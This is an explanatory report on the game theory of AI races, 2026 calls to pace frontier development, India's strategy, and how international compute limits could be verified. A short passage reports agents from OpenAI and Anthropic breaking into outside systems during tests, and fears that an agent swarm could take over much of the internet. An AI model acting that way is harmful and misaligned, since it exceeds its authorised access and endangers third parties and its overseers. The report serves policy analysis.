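For India, the list of 26 June matters more than the 18-day ban. If the US government comes to prefer approved lists for the strongest models, Indian banks and agencies will need a place on them before the next model like Mythos appears. CERT-In was still negotiating three months after the finance minister's meeting about the danger to banks. Agreeing on the security checks in advance would save some of that time, but the US government would still make the final decision.

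## Why do governments that fear AI still race to master it?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two American AI models because it feared what people could do with them. Three months later President Trump refused to slow down the companies that build such models. The usual explanation is that a country that slows down alone loses to its rival and makes nobody safer. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reasoning holds and how much risk it can lead a government to accept.

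### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes teams competing to build the first truly powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

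Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d, so winning is worth about s − d to the follower. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). It has no reason to overtake as long as s − d ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ d/e. The leader wants as much safety as possible without losing, so it chooses s = d/e, or 1 if d/e is greater than 1.

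If d = 0.2 and e = 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to overtake. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5) to the follower. If e rises to 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 per cent. If e is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

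Enmity also depends on how bad a team thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a government rates its own success at 1, a rival's at 0 and a disaster at −9. The model's scale sets a disaster at 0 and the government's own success at 1. On that scale the rival's success is worth 0.9, so the government's enmity, e, is only 0.1. With a lead of 0.2, this government would take every precaution. With a lead of 0.02, its safety level would be 0.2 and the risk of disaster would again be 80 per cent. So a government that fears a disaster may still run a large risk of one if its rival is close enough.

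### Does it help to know how far ahead a rival is?

Armstrong and his co-authors found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. They compare three situations: no team knows any capability, even its own; each team knows only its own; and every team knows them all. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and µ. The higher µ is, the more skill matters and the less a team gains by cutting corners. Their formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

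| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams are always safest when they know nothing, because a team that can't tell where it stands has less reason to think cutting corners will win the race. A leader that sees a rival just behind it knows how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead. The second row shows that when skill matters less and the teams are less hostile, it is safer for every team to know everything than for each to know only its own capability, because a team that knows only that it is weak will gamble.

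This seems to be an argument against laws that make developers disclose what their models can do, but *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different model. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of it. If the firms can hide new capabilities until deployment, one can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

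The two results differ because the teams in the 2013 model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to each other. Governments and companies can change course every month, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is more realistic in this respect. Without an agreement, knowing that a rival is close adds to the pressure to race, but once rivals have agreed to slow down, each needs to see whether the other is doing so.

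Fudenberg and Koh also show when two profit-seeking firms will hold back without a government making them. In their model, both firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing is no longer stable, but there is a stable outcome in which the leader pauses if it gets too far ahead of safety research. At intermediate risk, either outcome is stable, so it matters what each firm expects the other to do.

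For example, suppose two firms are level and their profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if both raced. If safety research advances half as fast as capability can, and both firms keep to its pace, their profits grow by 10 per cent a year without any risk of disaster. Both then do better by always keeping to that pace than by always racing if racing carries a risk of disaster above 10 per cent a year. If safety research advanced three-quarters as fast as capability, the threshold would be 5 per cent. These are high risks to accept because the firms count only their own lost profits, not the harm to everyone else.

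### What the race model leaves out

In the 2013 model, a race has one winner and one prize, and only the winner can cause a disaster. The 2026 incidents don't fit this model, because agents belonging to both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests when neither company had won the race. If any competitor can cause a disaster before the race is won, having many competitors is more dangerous than the model implies.

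Another assumption in the model is that safety only slows a team down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He says that many recruits chose the company for its responsible practices and that rivals then took more interest in copying them. His evidence comes from his own company's hiring. The argument is plausible for faults that customers and staff can see, such as an AI system that gives a bank wrong answers, but weaker for a rare disaster that would mostly hurt people who never bought the product.

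In the model, a team can reach any level of safety by spending enough, but in practice safety research also takes time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race shortens the time researchers have to study AI models at each level of capability and use them in safety research. If that is right, racing increases the risk even when every team spends the same share of its budget on safety.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

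Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the AI companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. A promise to hold back doesn't remove the incentive to race unless somebody enforces it.

The stag hunt is a more hopeful game. Two hunters can catch a stag only if both stay at their posts, but either can leave and catch a hare alone. If each trusts the other to stay, neither has a reason to leave, so cooperation is stable. But a hunter who expects the other to leave should go after a hare too.

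Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for superintelligence between the United States and China is what they call a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table lists the players in an order that reverses the last two figures, but their argument requires this reading.) A state that expects the other to hold back therefore gets 10 by holding back too, and only 2 by racing. If racing alone were worth 12 instead of 2, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

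The trust a state needs before restraint makes sense also depends on these payoffs. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability p, its expected payoff is 10p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so restraint is better when p is above 1/9. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above 1/2.

Katzke and Futerman argue against people who want the United States to race because superintelligence would give the first country that has it a decisive military advantage. If that is true, they reply, China and Russia would have reason to attack the American project before it was finished. A system powerful enough to defeat a great power could also destroy the country that owned it if it escaped control, and whoever controlled it could overthrow that country's government. For these reasons, they place a low value on racing alone.

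*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) counters that the danger of a shared catastrophe does not affect a country's decision to race. If a disaster would hurt a country equally whoever caused it, the country faces that danger whether it or its rival masters AI first. The only difference is who gets the prize, so both race however large the disaster would be. This argument holds if the rival is certain to go ahead and would run the same risk. It fails if one side's restraint would persuade the other to hold back, or if racing makes both take fewer precautions.

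Katzke and Futerman give the example of a United States that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise predicts that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. But if an agreement cut the chance that China would build superintelligence from 20 to 5 per cent, the same calculation would favour restraint.

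*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The model has not yet been peer reviewed. If the states think the harm from a catastrophe would be small compared with the benefit of winning, both race, especially when they are almost level. If they think the harm would be far greater than the benefit, both pause. In between, there are cases where each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. There are also cases where the leader pauses but the laggard races, because the leader's pause gives the laggard a chance to overtake.

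Which game the two governments are playing depends mostly on what each thinks it would gain by racing alone. Nobody can measure that gain in advance, so political leaders act on their beliefs about it. Trump stated his belief in September, in a series of social media posts saying that "whoever wins" AI wins. Leavy (2026) recounts this approvingly in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

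### How much is it worth to be first?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the economic version of that belief. Many historians have explained the rise of great powers by their lead in a few new industries, such as textiles or chemicals, where the first country to innovate makes most of the profit. Ding argues instead that a country's long-run growth is determined by how widely it adopts a general-purpose technology across its economy, according to Wellisz (2024) in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, a review for the International Monetary Fund.

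Electricity is the standard example. A power station does little for a country's growth until factories, shops and homes change how they work to use it. Jeffrey Ding explains in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that the country that adopts such a technology well throughout its economy gains more than the country that invented it. In his account, Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead because it adopted machine tools more widely in manufacturing and trained many more ordinary engineers.

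If Ding is right about AI, a country loses little by being six months late with a frontier model, as long as its firms can buy or download a good one soon afterwards. A rival's success would then be less threatening, which would lower e in Armstrong and his co-authors' model, and the leaders could take more safety precautions.

Ding's (2023) historical evidence may not fully apply to the AI race, for two reasons. First, he told the US Senate's intelligence committee that it concerned economic competition and had less bearing on other ways AI might affect national security. A model that finds software flaws before anyone can fix them is immediately useful to a spy agency, even if businesses never adopt it. Second, the technologies he studied did not improve themselves. AI companies now use their models to build the next ones, so a small lead might grow instead of disappearing. But the measured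 lag of open-weight models is still only months, which suggests that followers have kept up so far, at least with released models.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

Anthropic once pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is close to the race model's prediction that a company with a small lead will give up safety to keep it.

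In June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, Axios reported. The two decisions are consistent for a company that thinks it is in a stag hunt, where it would stop if the others did but won't stop alone.

Staff at several companies took the same position in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the first signatories included Amodei and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter says the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", according to Fortune (2026), and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. It does not ask anyone to slow down yet, so signing it required no sacrifice from a company.

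OpenAI paused its training for a while without waiting for its rivals, which no company would do in a strict prisoner's dilemma. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the attack on Hugging Face had forced the pause. But the pause was short, and it followed an embarrassing failure that had made the risk obvious to customers and politicians.

Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because the agents that attacked Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage if they had been more capable. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over much of the internet. He thought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels would greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for safety research.

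His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The second needs government help, partly because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed frontier AI development needed pacing, and that Amodei insisted any slowdown must not let China take the lead.

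Two other pressures to race would remain even if the companies trusted each other completely. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into the contest itself, the harm a company imposes on others without paying for it, and a preference for earlier rewards over later ones. A pact between companies mainly addresses the contest. Liability or safety laws would have to make companies take the harm to outsiders into account.

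Amodei wanted help from the United States and China, but neither government welcomed his plan. Trump said in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", the Associated Press reported, and days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes Global Times as calling the proposal an attempt to curb China's development and preserve an American monopoly. Yet in the same month the two governments announced their dialogue on AI, and in November President Xi called for more coordination on safety risks.

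The Chinese suspicion has some basis, because Amodei wants both to slow down and to tighten chip controls. In the race model, controls increase the American lead d, which lets American companies take more precautions. But if China sees the controls as an attempt to hold it back permanently, they also increase its enmity e. Nobody knows which effect is greater. Chinese companies are also racing on their own account. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited it as a reason not to stop.

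On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law with risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself. He rejected a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Lifland (2026) replied a day later in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. He proposes that the United States pause first to show it is serious, negotiate hard for an international deal, and resume slowly only if China refuses.

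Lifland's point about the lead applies even to Amodei's more modest aim. If the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by four to seven months, a slowdown of one or two years in the United States alone would outlast the lead. American laboratories may have better unreleased models, and export controls may slow China further, but together these would have to add at least five months to the largest measured lag to make even a one-year slowdown possible. A longer slowdown would need China's agreement.

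### India's attempt to catch up

India wants influence over AI, but it is far behind the United States and China. The IndiaAI Mission has ₹10,372 crore for five years, a little over $1 billion. Alibaba alone plans to invest more than forty times as much.

In February 2026 the government counted more than 38,000 processors in the mission's subsidised pool, against a target of 100,000. Abhishek Singh, who runs the mission, said then that India should have roughly 100,000 by the end of the year, according to Financial Express. A later count found more than 45,000, still less than half the target.

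If all 38,000 were Nvidia H100s in one data centre, working on a single model at 40 per cent of their top speed, they could do about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, just over the threshold in the American state laws. With 100,000 they could do 3 × 10²⁶, still less than the 5 × 10²⁶ that Epoch AI very tentatively estimates for Grok 4, a model from 2025. The processors are actually spread across several suppliers, many customers share them, and some are weaker than an H100. The mission can therefore support useful models but not one at today's frontier.

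The Indian models built so far bear this out. Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up that the government selected to build a sovereign model, launched two models in February 2026, the larger with 105 billion weights. In comparisons by Epoch AI and Britain's AI Security Institute, however, the leading open-weight models were Chinese and the leading closed ones were American. Models like Sarvam's can still be the best choice for Indian languages.

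The officials' main argument for building models anyway is strategic autonomy, the idea that no foreign government should be able to dictate India's choices. The 18-day suspension of Anthropic's models in June gave them a good example. Krishnan of the IT ministry says the government wants to develop every layer at home, from computing capacity to applications, using "a judicious mix" of Indian and foreign technology because India is an open economy. In July the government approved ₹127,500 crore for chip design and manufacturing, more than twelve times the AI mission's budget, but Financial Express points out that the country still depends on foreign processors. Having its own model protects India if it loses access to foreign ones, but a ban on chips could still prevent it from training the next model.

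Much of India's programme fits Ding's argument better than it fits a race. *India AI Governance Guidelines*, the government's February summary, describes a "deployment-first philosophy" and lists more than 9,500 shared datasets, 570 training labs, mostly in smaller cities, and support for 13,500 students. It also says that nearly 90 per cent of start-ups use AI in some form, though this figure doesn't show how much they gain from it. The guidelines' principle of "Innovation over Restraint" also fits Ding's argument.

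India is more cautious about restraints on weapons. In December 2023 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human decision. It passed by 152 votes to 4, with India, Russia, Belarus and Mali voting against. The resolution mainly asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views, and it banned nothing. A year later a second resolution, which called for consultations in New York, passed by 166 votes to 3, and India abstained.

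Indian diplomats said that autonomous weapons should be discussed in the existing Geneva talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and that a binding treaty was premature. Those talks work by consensus, so any military power can block an agreement. In February 2026 India did vote for the UN's scientific panel on AI, whose mandate excludes military uses. India seems willing to support international work on AI as long as it does not limit India's armed forces.

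### Restraint or catching up?

There is a strong case that India would gain more if the leading AI powers held back than if it tried to join them. A disaster caused by an American or Chinese laboratory would harm India too, but India has almost no say in the precautions those laboratories take. Slower progress at the frontier would give Indian banks and hospitals more time to repair their software. India would give up little, because no Indian company would have to stop a training run. And if Ding is right, most of the economic gain will come from using models that already exist.

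The first argument for catching up is that India's own restraint would change nothing. In the race model with known capabilities, the leader's safety depends only on the gap to its nearest rival, so a distant third country does not affect the danger. A country that relies on foreign models and chips can also lose access to them at any time, as the June order and the abandoned American quota on chips showed. Roussel and colleagues also show that a laggard may be tempted to speed up when the leaders pause, because that is its best chance of closing the gap.

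India has a historical reason to distrust agreements that restrain latecomers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognised five nuclear powers and barred all other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory, never joined and tested its own device in 1974. It would object in the same way to a treaty that let today's AI leaders keep their models and forbade others to match them.

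India has a convincing case for catching up in the ability to run, adapt and test good models, which it can afford. The case for trying to reach the frontier is much weaker. India's present budget is far too small, and if a much larger one succeeded, India would become a close rival, which would give the leaders another reason to cut their precautions. India can therefore support a limit on the largest training runs without giving up anything it could soon have. It would lose only if the limit also covered smaller models or the chips it needs for ordinary use, so it has good reason to ask for a guaranteed supply of both in return for its support.

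## Could a limit on AI be verified and enforced between states?

A government that limits its own AI development will want to know whether its rival is doing the same. Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody in either country would train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP unless the other side's inspectors could check the work. Their current talks have not got that far. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into four checks. Inspectors have to confirm that each declared training run happened as described, that the resulting model meets the rules (for example, by passing a safety test), that the declared data centres did no undeclared work, and that no data centre is missing from the list. A government that wants to cheat will choose whichever check is easiest to evade, so all four have to be reliable.

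The same checks would also work for a limit on large-scale use, because running a model for millions of people also takes thousands of chips. A limit on possession would have to apply to chips rather than models, because inspectors can count servers but cannot search every drive that might hold a copy of a model.

### Counting chips and visiting data centres

The simplest tool is a register of every advanced AI chip, with its owner and location. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) estimate that governments could set one up in less than a year. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

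No international register of AI chips exists yet. New chips would be fairly easy to register, because fewer than 20 factories make them, but the millions already sold would be harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch could trace 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify the owners of many of the rest, but would still leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If a tenth of those were in one place and as powerful as H100s, they could do 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months. A state could also divert new chips in transit or, as smugglers already do, put copied serial numbers on dummy machines.

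Inspectors would visit the data centres on the register to check that the chips were there. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If 1 per cent of the chips were missing, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. States have accepted similar visits before. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites the New START treaty, which let the United States and Russia each inspect the other's nuclear forces 18 times a year, and the short-notice inspections that chemical weapons inspectors can make. Governments could begin inspecting data centres without any new technology if they agreed to let inspectors in.

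Because a count of chips does not show how they were used, a data centre would also keep a record of every job, and inspectors would check that the jobs added up to nearly all the work the chips could have done. Suppose a centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 95 per cent of three months' work. The missing 5 per cent is about 1.1 million chip-hours, or 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40 per cent of top speed. That amount hardly matters under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but it could hide a violation of MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that much.

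The operator could also falsify the records, so inspectors would rerun a sample of the jobs and compare the results. Amodo Design, a start-up, is developing a way to do this, according to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026). But the jobs contain the developer's most valuable secrets, so inspectors would have to rerun them in a data centre that both governments trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

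They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. An operator could link 128 chips closely but give them only a slow connection to everything else. That connection would be fast enough to send text answers to users but too slow for the constant exchange of data that training a large model requires. Inspectors could check the hardware without seeing any code. But better methods of training across distant sites would weaken the limit. Where no method gives enough certainty, MIRI's draft would require operators to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

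Governments may refuse this much access. In 1963 the United States asked for seven inspections a year under a ban on nuclear tests, because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three. According to War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative*, they failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests. In AI too, a check that gives one side more assurance may reveal more of the other's secrets. An agreement might therefore cover only what governments can check without much intrusion.

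### Looking for hidden data centres

Inspectors visit the sites that a government declares. To find a secret data centre, other states would look for its cooling equipment, heat and electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs are weaker for smaller data centres. The last column of the table adds how much training each data centre could do in three months at 40 per cent of its top speed.

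| H100s | Power | What a satellite could see | FLOP in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | 3 × 10²³ |

One program for spotting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. Electricity records can also miss small sites, because 100 chips use no more power than an ordinary medium-sized business. A data centre draws about the same power day and night, but so do cold stores, telephone exchanges and cryptocurrency mines.

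A government can make detection harder by putting chips underground, releasing their heat into a lake, or building beside a power station that masks their electricity use. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out a secret site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be hard to hide.

States already have satellites and need nobody's permission to use them. The first nuclear arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union were checked only by satellites and similar remote methods, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). For AI, remote methods could help police a high limit but not a low one. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would need about ten months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell to a third every year, a capability that first took the site ten months would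 take it about one month two years later. Baker and colleagues accept that verification probably cannot hold back a fixed capability indefinitely. They see it as a way to oversee the newest models while others prepare defences.

### Chips that report on themselves

Checking a chip's location remotely could save inspectors some visits. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a server in Singapore within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,500 kilometres away, so it cannot be in Beijing. The chip signs its reply with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in its place. In late 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought chips secure enough to resist a capable government were at least two years away.

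Weaker location checks might still catch smugglers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks for exported chips and make exporters tell the US government if a chip turned up in the wrong place, according to the Atlantic Council's *How the Chip Security Act could usher in an era*.

A meter on the chip could go further and count its calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but its counters are meant for finding faults, and a determined operator could tamper with them. Ansari cites an estimate that secure features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. If chip companies started now, inspectors could start relying on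 these features sometime between about 2032 and 2034.

In 2021, Nvidia tried something similar on a small scale by selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected cryptocurrency mining. Wasil and colleagues treat the cards as a precedent. But miners defeated the restriction in little more than a year, and a government would have far more resources than the miners had.

China would also have to trust that American chips would not spy on it or shut down in a crisis. According to Free Times, Nvidia faced a rebuke in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely. Separate monitoring devices could reduce this problem because both governments could examine them before installation. Baker and colleagues suggest devices that copy the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure the chips' power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without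 Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a data centre and the outside world, but does not address hidden data centres.

Engineers could add some of these devices to existing machines, but Baker and colleagues expect that, without much more research, states could get around both the devices and the chips' own features. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to speed up that research so that an agreement is possible between governments that distrust each other.

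### Whistleblowers

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. If each of 300 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, inspectors would have a 95 per cent chance of hearing from at least one. With 20 people, the chance falls to 18 per cent. A government hiding a project would therefore keep the team small and choose loyal staff, which may become easier as AI agents take over more of the work.

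The US Securities and Exchange Commission already pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Wasil and colleagues cite three people who received $83 million for exposing misuse of customers' money at the bank Merrill Lynch. An AI treaty would also have to protect engineers who told foreign inspectors about a state project, because either government might now prosecute them for espionage. Since a government could stop staff from contacting inspectors, Wasil and colleagues suggest regular interviews in person.

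Banks and customs offices could also report unusual purchases of chips, although a shell company can hide the buyer and a country may be able to make its own chips. Spies can look for violations too, but a government may be unwilling to reveal how it obtained the evidence. Baker and colleagues would combine reports from staff, interviews and intelligence with the technical methods, so a cheat would have to evade several independent checks.

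### India and nuclear control

India has been a target of such controls. It stayed out of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognised a state as a nuclear power only if it had exploded a device before 1967. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor from Canada, using heavy water from the United States. It had promised to use both for peaceful purposes, and it called the test a peaceful explosion.

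Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries, including both superpowers, formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1992 the group began requiring, as a general condition of sale, that countries without recognised nuclear-weapon status open all their nuclear facilities to international inspectors, and India refused. The controls made India's nuclear power programme slower and more expensive, and by 2008 its reactors were short of uranium. But India learned to make much of what it could not buy, and it tested nuclear weapons again in 1998.

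In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to make an exception for India. Under the arrangement, India agreed to put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons. It kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty.

The nuclear approach of controlling scarce inputs can also be applied to AI, because AI chips depend on ASML's lithography machines and on high-bandwidth memory that only three companies make. However, the Nuclear Suppliers Group included both the United States and the Soviet Union, while the United States uses today's chip controls against China, which is building its own chip industry and could eventually supply other countries.

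This time India has sided with the suppliers. It signed the San Francisco declaration, which commits the United States and nine partners to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). When asked about the declaration, China's foreign ministry said it opposed closed, exclusive groups.

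Resentment of a two-class system would probably carry over from the nuclear treaty too. MIRI's *Summary* describes a draft treaty with an executive council that could change the treaty and carry out independent checks. Only the United States and China would sit on the council at first, and perhaps always. The draft is fairer than the nuclear treaty in one respect, because the two leaders would have to stop as well. But India would have no vote on rules that provide for monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. The 2008 exception also gives other countries reason to suspect that the rules will be relaxed for a partner Washington wants.

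Much of nuclear control has no equivalent in AI. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can be copied almost for free and kept in thousands of places at once. The compute needed for a given AI capability also keeps falling, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb is roughly fixed by physics.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure what they are looking for. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by the radiation from their warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that no comparable method can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do.

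The 2008 nuclear arrangement left eight Indian reactors outside inspection. A similar exemption for a few large military data centres would not work in an AI agreement, because a government could train the forbidden model there and copy it to every other site.

### Penalties for breaking an agreement

A state that expects no consequences for breaking a limit will not worry much about being caught. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors who find something suspicious first ask for an explanation, then investigate, and then demand more access or a temporary pause at the site. If the violation proves serious, the other parties could stop complying, impose sanctions or cut off the state's chip supply.

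India's experience suggests that sanctions may not work well. The United States imposed them after India's 1998 nuclear tests and lifted most of them within about three years, although India had kept its weapons. Denying a country chips affects AI more directly, but it takes time to work. A country that has already stockpiled 100,000 chips could finish a forbidden training run before it needed more.

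The threat is also one-sided, because the United States can cut off India's chips and India has nothing comparable to withhold. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in theory stop supplying the American chip industry, but both depend on American military protection. China has more leverage through rare-earth metals. In an agreement between the two largest powers, the most credible penalty for a violation is probably that the other side would resume training. This works only if inspectors find the violation early enough for the other side to catch up.

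### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research group; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Each state would know this and hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

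Sabotage could begin with hacking or corrupting a model during training, and escalate to destroying data centres or chip factories. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists precedents, including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme. The paper argues that such a system would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could sabotage it.

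Critics doubt that states could meet those conditions. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang acknowledge. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the limits a state must not cross are unclear and that rivals could not monitor them. It also questions whether sabotage could prevent a state from making progress. The best-known sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer that kept copies of its model's weights elsewhere might recover more quickly.

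The high stakes also make the decision to attack unstable. Suppose a government thinks that a rival's superintelligence would be ten times as bad for it as a war, and that sabotage would certainly work but carry a 50 per cent risk of war. It then gains by attacking once it thinks the rival has more than a 5 per cent chance of imminent success. Intelligence about a secret laboratory is unlikely to distinguish a 3 per cent chance from an 8 per cent one. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects also become very resistant to hacking, deterrence will depend on the threat of missile strikes.

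Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn these threats into stable deterrence. They are probably right about the threats, and MIRI agrees that states would not remain passive. But stable deterrence would need much of the same information as a treaty. Governments that could obtain it would do better to use it for inspections, which leave time to ask for an explanation before anyone attacks.

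### What could middle powers do together?

India cannot deter either superpower on its own, and an agreement between the two might ignore its interests. One proposal is a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory whose members share equipment that none could afford alone. DQ India's *Why India may need a middle-power AI alliance to secure digital sovereignty* presents the argument that India would do better developing a shared model with other countries than working alone.

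Even a large group of countries could not match American spending. Brookings cites an estimate that private investors put about $286 billion into American AI in 2025, and notes that five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on all their capital projects in 2026. Brookings recommends that middle powers concentrate on critical and regulated uses, where security, reliability and control matter more than cost. For India, that might mean a shared model for hospitals or power grids that no foreign government could switch off.

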